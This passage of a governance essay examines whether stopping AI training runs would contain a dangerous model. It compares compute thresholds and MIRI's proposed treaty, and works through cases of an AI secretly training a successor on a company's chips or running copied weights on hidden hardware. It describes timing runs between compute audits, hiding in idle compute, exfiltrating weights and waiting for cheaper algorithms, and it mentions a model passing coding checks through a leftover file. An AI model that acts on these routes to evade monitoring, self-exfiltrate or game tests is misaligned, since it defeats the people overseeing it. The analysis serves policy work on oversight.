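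Much smaller companies can do this too. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, made its Composer 1.5 model by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the pretrained model it already had. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it on more code and then applied reinforcement learning. The result ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

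Reinforcement learning can now use as much compute as pretraining for frontier models. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly split its compute for Grok 4 about evenly between the two, but that performance doesn't seem to have improved much as a result. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are more than a hundred times larger, so their best share could be quite different.

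Reinforcement learning also uses less of each chip's capacity than pretraining does. If it made up half of a 10²⁷ FLOP run, that half would occupy 320,000 H100s for 90 days at 20% utilization, or 1.3 million at 5%, the lowest figure that Epoch AI assumes. Nathan Lambert, who studies post-training, warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining was in early 2023. An outside run of this kind would need as many chips as pretraining, although it could spread them over many sites more easily.

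Small models need much less hardware. Du (2026), in *PocketRL*, trained a model with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning on one consumer graphics chip in under eight hours for $4.71. A model with 27 billion weights needed four such chips. A search for data centers would not find runs this small, but the resulting models are far behind the frontier.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can improve a given model. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as inference does for the same benefit. The main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times more inference compute, the model's score on a math contest rose from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning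 compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes. It also cites a much smaller-scale study in which a better algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement.

Even if Epoch AI is right, the easiest increases in reinforcement learning are probably over. A 20-fold increase takes little extra compute when reinforcement learning uses 1% of the compute, but once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase takes as much as ten pretraining runs.

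The method also needs tasks with answers that software can check. SemiAnalysis reports that it has worked best in math and programming, and that models struggled to improve where success is harder to define. Even in programming, the checks can fail. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that was told to rebuild a deleted feature and worked out part of the missing code from a file left behind by another program. An AI that trained its successor this way could produce a model that is good at passing tests but not much better at research.

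Cursor and OpenAI had both done well from post-training, but they have gone back to pretraining. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra, and Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Both companies evidently still expected a bigger model to be worth the cost.

### Distillation from another model

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's answers, which often include written reasoning. It learns much more from these than from ordinary text, which is why the 2023 estimate was a tenfold gain for 2.5% of the original training compute. Distillation is also one reason small models now match the large ones of a year or two ago. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their scores may overstate their ability. There is probably also a size below which a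 model can't become a good general agent, even with distillation.

Distillation normally produces a student model no better than its teacher, so it doesn't help the strongest AI unless that AI can teach itself. A model gives better answers when it thinks for a long time than when it answers at once, so a developer could train it to give those better answers immediately, let the improved model think for a long time, and repeat.

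This worked for the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and chose its moves by searching through thousands of continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, which made the next search stronger. After 36 hours of training, it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it rated 5,185 with search, while the best human players rated in the low 3,000s. Without search it still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

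Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that language models might improve through the same steps, possibly with less time between them than between major pretraining runs. But most research lacks Go's exact rules and clear winner. By October 2025, he had added that the absence of any known success with language models "should give pause".

Composer 2.5 is a modest step in this direction. When the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point and trained the model to behave without the hint as it did with it, so the teacher and student had the same weights. But Cursor aimed to correct particular habits, which is much easier than making a model smarter in general.

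*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that the conditions for a full loop are in place, because models are getting smaller relative to the compute that goes into them and cheaper to run. Outsiders can't see whether any company has closed the loop.

The hardware needed for one round depends on how many tokens the model has to generate. As a rough rule, the compute to generate one token is about the square root of the model's training compute in FLOP, or 3 × 10¹³ FLOP for a model of Astra's size. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it. A round with a trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 40,000 H100s for 90 days, and a round with ten billion tokens would take 400 H100s for the same period. If ten billion tokens were enough, this route could produce a successor on rented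 chips. No experiment on a frontier model has shown how many tokens are enough.

### Scaffolding

Scaffolding improves a model's results by calling it repeatedly, without changing its weights. LATS, the agent in the 2023 table, explored several solutions to a programming problem and learned from its failed attempts. Its gain of more than 10 required no training, but each answer took about 80 times as much compute. Parsel, another program from that period, had the model split a coding problem into small functions and tested combinations of them. It solved 75% more problems than sampling answers directly from the model did.

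Davidson and colleagues found that many of these methods work only when the model is large enough, because a weak model that checks its own work often approves its own errors. Even more recent agents have limits. METR found that its agents stalled on AI research after spending a few thousand dollars.

A better scaffold doesn't create a successor in the strict sense, because the model stays the same, but the distinction may not matter much to someone worried about what the AI can do. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's abilities can lie in the scaffolding as much as in the model. Abilities can also move from one to the other. For example, during reinforcement learning, Cursor taught Composer 1.5 to write itself a summary when it runs out of room for more text, a job that a scaffold could do.

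Writing a better scaffold takes only programming, so no physical control can prevent an AI from doing it. Limits on chips restrict how many copies of the model the scaffold can call and how often.

### Longer and parallel inference

A model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and picking the best. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 how much training this can replace. The last two columns below apply their estimates to a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

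| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces | A model this size could then match it | H100s to train that model in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100 times | 10 times | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
| Reasoning in steps, or tasks that divide into parts | 100–1,000 times | 100 times | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 |
| Answers that are cheap to check, with many attempts | 100,000–1,000,000 times | 1,000–10,000 times | 10²³–10²⁴ FLOP | 32–320 |

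Villalobos and Atkinson saw the last kind of trade only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. Much of AI research probably doesn't qualify, because checking an answer takes expensive experiments. They also compared their methods with models like GPT-4, which answered without much reasoning. Today's models already reason at length, so they already have some of the gain from this trade.

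Ord's rule of thumb, based on such estimates, is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used 10,000 times more inference compute would then perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). A legal limit on training compute set between those two figures would not cover the first model.

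Ruiloba Portilla tested the tradeoff between training and inference compute on newer models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold saving in training compute requires 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude), but these token counts differ only 14-fold. Both figures are within the range from 2023.

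The same data make Ord's example look unlikely for most tasks. In every period, scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training did better at any given number of tokens. The gap between more and less trained models was also wider on some hard tests. OpenAI released two open models together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer service tasks. Epoch AI likewise finds that the trade between training and inference compute works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

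Newer models, though, can usually make use of more tokens before their scores level off. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving with far more compute per task than they ever used in training. He expects this ability to grow as models get better at managing long texts and working in teams. If so, a safety test with a modest compute budget would understate what a model can do for someone willing to use more.

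Longer inference also leaves the weights unchanged, so it produces no successor by itself, but it gives the owner early access to some of a successor's abilities at a high running cost. Villalobos and Atkinson pointed out that a company could use a model boosted this way to speed up its own AI research, even if the model was too expensive to sell.

In 2025, Ord described what would follow for governments if ability comes from inference. A new model would be expensive to use at first, so fewer copies could work at once. A thief who stole the weights would still have to pay for the chips to run them. Developers would depend less on single huge data centers, which would make their best models harder to track. Limits on training compute would also become less reliable. Ord first wrote of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but in October he softened this to "complicate", partly because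 the most capable models are still likely to be those with the most training. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers are already expected to account for inference when they assess risk, but Ansari finds no mention of it in the training thresholds themselves.

### The hardware needed to run a model

A model with a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen H100s, because each chip holds 80 gigabytes. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would hold the model, with a little room left for the text it is processing. The figures in the table are based on 32 chips per copy, in line with the earlier estimate of a few dozen, and 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling.

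| Copies of the model loaded | H100s | Total power | How easy to find, if all in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 54 kW | Fits in a room |
| 10 | 320 | 0.5 MW | Easy to rent, looks like any small data center |
| 100 | 3,200 | 5 MW | Satellites would probably miss it |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 54 MW | Satellites would probably find it |
| 10,000 | 320,000 | 540 MW | As large as the 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP |

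Each loaded copy can also work on many tasks at once, because the chips can apply the same weights to a batch of requests. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies. His estimate is compatible with the last row if each loaded copy handles a hundred or more tasks at once. Ten loaded copies on 320 chips could then act as a thousand workers. But if each task took 100 times as much inference, those thousand workers would get through only as much work as ten.

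Inference on the scale of a large company takes as much hardware as a big training run, but it doesn't need a large site, because copies of the model can run in different buildings or countries. A thousand loaded copies spread across a hundred places would need 320 chips in each. Finding them would depend on sales records and cloud companies' knowledge of their customers. Plenty of suitable hardware exists outside the leading companies, which together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI.

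The hardware needed for a given result is also shrinking. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 generated only 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell only threefold in those eight months. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the decline at about 13-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla found a median of 73-fold for the cost of running one collection of benchmarks, and 27-fold by another method that left out an outlier.

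With a tenfold fall each year, work that takes 32,000 chips today would take 320 in two years. That overstates what a hidden AI would gain, because part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and part from new, smaller models that somebody had to train. An AI with old chips and old weights would benefit only from better software for running them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that a factor of about 1.8 came from something other than more hardware.

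### Why blocking training doesn't contain a model that exists

A ban on large training runs would not stop anyone with a finished model's weights from running it, fine-tuning it, building scaffolding around it or giving it more time to think. Barnett therefore argues that a ban has to come before the first dangerous model. After that, nobody could verify that the model had been deleted, so governments would have to control the chips that can run it as well as those that can train it, which he considers much harder.

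Restrictions on post-training face the same difficulty. MIRI's proposed treaty, as Ruiloba Portilla describes it, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³. At 20% utilization, 64 H100s could reach the post-training limit in 90 days, so inspectors would have to know about clusters that draw only about 110 kilowatts.

Controls on inference are fairly well developed, at least where the operator cooperates. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that major providers already used the technology behind 15 of them commercially. None was adequate against a capable government running the model on its own hardware. Fine-tuning could also remove the safeguards inside a model, though a cloud provider could still cut off the customer.

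Physical limits would still reduce what an existing model could do. Barnett notes that a model that is dangerous only with a very large amount of inference may need the big clusters that governments would already be watching. An AI with 320 chips could run ten loaded copies but not ten thousand. However, if a single running copy is dangerous, governments would have to find every group of 32 chips in the world, and nobody has proposed a way to do that.

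## Judging whether a stop would hold, and for how long

How well a stop would hold depends mostly on who owns the chips and what the AI already has. The three cases below are invented. All three assume that training a successor takes 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of 2026, and that the chips use the same share of their capacity as Meta's did when it trained Llama 3.1. The known campus is Colossus 2, which has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. A court needs two weeks to order a halt, and the company checks its computing records once a month.

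| | Run the developer wants | Run without permission | Copied weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁷ FLOP: 26 days on the whole campus, or 90 days on 29% of it | 10²⁶ FLOP of further training on the AI's own weights: 90 days on 3% of the campus | 320 H100s, which do 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year |
| Who could notice | The staff, and any outside evaluators working among them | The company, if its records cover nearly all its computing time | A cloud provider or landlord, perhaps the utility |
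| Who could act | The company, or a court if it refuses | The company | The chips' owner, or the police |
| How fast | Seconds for the company, two weeks for a court | Minutes once someone notices, which could take a month | Minutes once someone finds it, which could take years |
| Low-compute route that remains | Post-training the company's existing model | Running or fine-tuning weights that the AI has copied out | Fine-tuning, scaffolding and longer inference |

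### A run the developer wants

If the company uses the whole campus, the run is 54% complete when the court order arrives. Finishing it elsewhere in 90 days would take about 150,000 H100s, which only a few companies have. If the company spreads the run over 90 days, it is 16% complete when the order arrives. The stop would probably hold in either case, as long as the order also covered the company's other sites and any rival willing to continue training from the checkpoint.

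The court has to learn about the run before it can act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and that a White House accord encourages other companies to do the same. Such evaluators could report a run on its first day but couldn't halt it.

An order that banned only pretraining would leave the company with a leading model and a million chips to improve it through post-training. OpenAI got from o1 to o3 that way. The order would have to cover large post-training runs too, and a judge would need a definition of "large".

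### A run without permission

The 10²⁶ FLOP in this case is roughly the compute needed for one round in which a model is trained on a trillion tokens of its own best output. Nobody has shown that such a round would produce a successor, so this assumption is the most speculative.

Training the successor on this campus would take the equivalent of all its chips for 2.6 days. The AI could use 3% of the chips for 90 days, or 10% for 26 days. If the company checked monthly, the slower run would be at most a third finished at the first check, but the faster one could start and finish between two checks. If the company checked weekly, the AI would need 37% of the chips to finish unseen, and researchers waiting for those chips would surely complain.

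The checks also have to be detailed. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that companies regularly report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such accounts, because the obvious way around a limit is to use chips that nobody is monitoring. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example disclosure in which 64% of a company's compute goes to research on making AI more capable and 7% sits idle. A run on 3% of the chips would use less than half of that idle compute, so auditors would have to check individual jobs to catch it.

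Once the company knows, it can interrupt the training, as OpenAI did with its own in July. But ending the job isn't enough if the AI has already sent its weights somewhere else. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. Unless the company can rule out such a copy, it has to assume it faces a hidden AI as well.

### Copied weights and 320 chips

At first, the hidden AI cannot realistically pretrain a successor, because 320 H100s would need 250 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Better algorithms quickly shorten that time. The table shows how long the run would take for different start dates if the compute needed falls threefold a year (slow progress) or tenfold a year (fast progress).

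| Start of the run | Length with slow progress | Length with fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 250 years | 250 years |
| In 1 year | 83 years | 25 years |
| In 2 years | 28 years | 2.5 years |
| In 3 years | 9 years | 3 months |
| In 4 years | 3 years | 9 days |
| In 5 years | 1 year | 22 hours |

An AI that starts too early gets stuck with a slow method, so it does better to wait. If the run would take *L* years with today's methods and *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly saving, the earliest possible finish is

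(1 + ln(*g* × *L*)) / *g*

years from now. That gives six years with slow progress and a little over three with fast progress. Within a five-year horizon, then, the limit on chips just about holds in the slow case and fails during the fourth year in the fast one.

Both dates could be too early or too late. They assume that the AI gets every new method as soon as someone finds it, so they are too early if companies keep their methods secret. They are also too early if the copied model is already as good as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, because the run would then only produce its equal. But they are too late if a model can improve itself by learning from ten billion tokens of its own best work, because the hidden AI could do a round of that training in under four months today.

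The AI could also spend those years running about ten loaded copies of itself. A stop that only prevents pretraining leaves it free to earn money, look for more chips and recruit people.

### What a halt to one pretraining run achieves

Anthropic provided a real test of a partial stop in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gives the reasons as better alignment and security for the weights. He says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

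EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development. Smaller-scale research continued, but Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees out of the teams that advance the frontier.

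The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress. In the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland and his colleagues consider slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The main reason is that research continued. Anthropic's researchers kept their chips and existing models, so for six weeks they lost only the extra help that a newer model would have given them. If that model would have made research 5% to 7% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by two or three days. This simple calculation helps explain the estimate but omits most of what the model behind the estimate includes.

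A company can also catch up after a stop ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that if only pretraining stops, better algorithms accumulate unused and the next run benefits from all of them at once. Six weeks of algorithmic progress would shorten a 90-day run by 11 days if the rate of progress is threefold a year, and by 21 days if it is tenfold.

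The same group's estimates for other measures are much larger:

| Measure | Modeled delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before doing AI research | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| Every new model waits 60–90 days | 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| Research on capabilities gets at most 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

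A waiting period has more effect than Anthropic's postponement of a single run because it applies to every new model. Even so, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited, they explain, because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result doesn't independently confirm that project's own figures.

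The cap on research compute has the largest effect. This fits with OpenAI's 2024 spending, when less than a tenth of its research compute went to the final training runs of released models, so stopping only those runs would have left the rest untouched. Larsen and Dean still expect that a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

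OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another partial stop, in which companies agree not to push pretraining loss below a certain level until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That model could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

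One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't tell without audited accounts of how the company uses its chips.

### An agreement meant to stop all the routes

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China to close the remaining routes at the same time. They propose a coalition because they expect that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The agreement would last until researchers could show that they knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

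The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban starts at a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute to train as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

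Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside a monitored facility, even by registering them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed Meta achieved, they would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a legal private cluster would be of little use for breaking the ban. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs would be much harder to enforce than the ban.

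Governments would have to find the chips already sold as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Even if new production soon far exceeds the old stock, the same number of unmonitored chips could still support a hidden training run of the same size.

The agreement would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. This is its most unusual part, and the calculations for the hidden AI show why Scher and colleagues want it. The table gives the earliest date at which a hidden cluster could finish a training run that today takes 10²⁷ FLOP. The last row uses an assumed rate of progress under a ban.

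| Yearly fall in compute needed | With 320 H100s | With 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| Threefold | 6 years | 8.7 years |
| 1.25-fold | 22 years | 36 years |

If progress is threefold a year, removing 95% of the hidden chips extends a halt by less than three years. Slowing progress to 1.25-fold a year extends it by 16 years, even if no chips are removed. A halt that has to last for decades therefore can't rely on controlling chips alone.

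Scher and colleagues argue that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch has to shrink threefold each year too. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three years. They also worry about sudden advances, such as the Transformer, which they credit with about two years of normal progress at once, and about new kinds of AI that need little computing from the start.

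Governments would enforce the research limits by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited work. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be evidence of banned research.

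The agreement would change all three worked cases. The sanctioned run would be illegal, and inspectors would already be on site. If the monitoring worked, it would detect a hijacked run as training on chips meant for inference. The hidden AI would have twenty times the permitted number of chips, but someone would still have to find them, and no one could interview the AI about its research while it stayed hidden.

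The AI could also split up or move to a legal cluster, because 16 H100s are enough to run one copy. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement controls training and would need more invasive rules if a dangerous model already existed. They wrote that the agreement would probably be sufficient "if implemented today". That claim looks less secure now, because agents at OpenAI have since become able to finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

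### Objections to the agreement

Amodei thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialized systems such as self-driving cars. They also say no other field would accept even a 10% chance of human extinction.

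The disagreement about whether a long stop is worth it is therefore largely about the size of the risk, and neither side can demonstrate its estimate. If Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risk very small, decades without better AI would be a terrible loss, counting the diseases it might have cured. That loss would be easy to justify if alignment turns out to be as hard as MIRI expects.

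The objection about liberty is that governments would watch data centers, track scientists and forbid some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and admit that a government could abuse these powers. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly and sharing control among countries. They add that without an agreement, superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivaled power.

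That reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. The surveillance would begin immediately, and a government could misuse it from the start. But the United States already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of some nuclear research, so the proposal mostly extends existing practice.

A country could evade enforcement by hiding chips, or by expelling the inspectors and training openly. With a campus like Colossus 2, it could finish a training run of Astra's size in 26 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Destroying the existing chips and the factories' ability to make more might leave a country needing a decade or longer to rebuild, but they prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using AI. They rely instead on sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures to stop a country that starts training openly, though sanctions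 would have very little time to work against a 26-day run.

They also concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. They propose building it in stages, starting with transparency between countries. Lifland would go faster. He wants companies to pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

### Legal thresholds that stop nothing

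Governments already use training compute in their laws, but for a different purpose.

| Threshold | H100s to reach it in 90 days | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, proposed by MIRI | 3 | The developer needs approval |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, proposed by MIRI | 320 | Training is illegal |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, European Union's AI Act | 3,200 | The developer has to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
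| 10²⁶ FLOP, California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 32,000 | The developer has to report serious incidents, and the largest companies must publish a safety framework |

A developer that meets these legal duties can train a model of any size. Training Astra took about a hundred times as much compute as the European threshold and ten times as much as the Californian one. The laws use compute to decide which companies should have extra obligations, and a rough indicator is good enough for that because misclassifying a few models does little harm. But a ban with too high a threshold could allow the successor it was meant to prevent.

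The duties can still help someone else stop a run. Under the AI Act, a company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Officials could learn of a 90-day run with most of it still ahead, but a 26-day run would be half finished by then.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed similar duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. It noted that the FLOP needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense if so. The financial test spares small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt the hidden AI, whose 320 chips could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about two and a half years on a far smaller budget.

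### What governments couldn't undo

Some changes would make a later stop harder, and others would make it impossible. Barnett sorts fifteen such changes by how easily governments could reverse them.

| How reversible | Change |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody credibly threatens to enforce the rules |
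| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production; training over many sites improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer inference replace training compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases an AI that can survive without people |

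Most of the reversible changes are political, since researchers who have learned a better algorithm will still know it later. A country that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a frightening incident. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

The classification is Barnett's judgment and doesn't include probabilities, but it shows how one change can lead to another. Eight of the other fourteen changes could directly lead to the development of a dangerous model, including lost chips, better algorithms and refused inspections. Two of the eight, defeated monitoring and refused inspections, are reversible by themselves, but the development of a dangerous model that could follow is not reversible.

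Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. An AI able to train a dangerous successor therefore counts, even if it has never harmed anyone. By that definition, the time to stop is before such an AI exists, which is earlier than the training run for its successor.

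Deleting the model afterwards wouldn't restore the earlier situation, because the developer couldn't prove the deletion to anyone else. Inspectors can count chips and watch someone destroy them, but training leaves behind many copies of the weights, and inspectors would have to show that nobody had kept one. Even a complete, tamper-proof record of every file transfer wouldn't prove this. Barnett notes that weights could leak from the hardware in ways such a record doesn't capture, and that the developer could take them much more easily than an outsider could. Someone could also have copied the weights before the inspectors arrived.

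A rival government therefore has good reason to doubt that the other side deleted its model, even if it did. The rival may keep or train its own model in case the other side lied. Barnett concludes that once a dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor what its developer runs and watch for stolen weights, but that even this may be too late.

If the copy belongs to an AI that can find its own computers, the options become drastic. Barnett cites a report from the research organization RAND that considered shutting down the internet worldwide or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses like those from high-altitude nuclear explosions. Barnett judges that even these measures might fail.

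Nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Barnett warns that governments may recognize it only after passing it, and recommends cheap precautions that keep a later stop possible. One is to rent chips to small customers through the cloud instead of selling them. If an AI rented 320 H100s, the provider would know where they were and could switch them off, whereas anyone trying to stop an AI that owned its chips would first have to find it.
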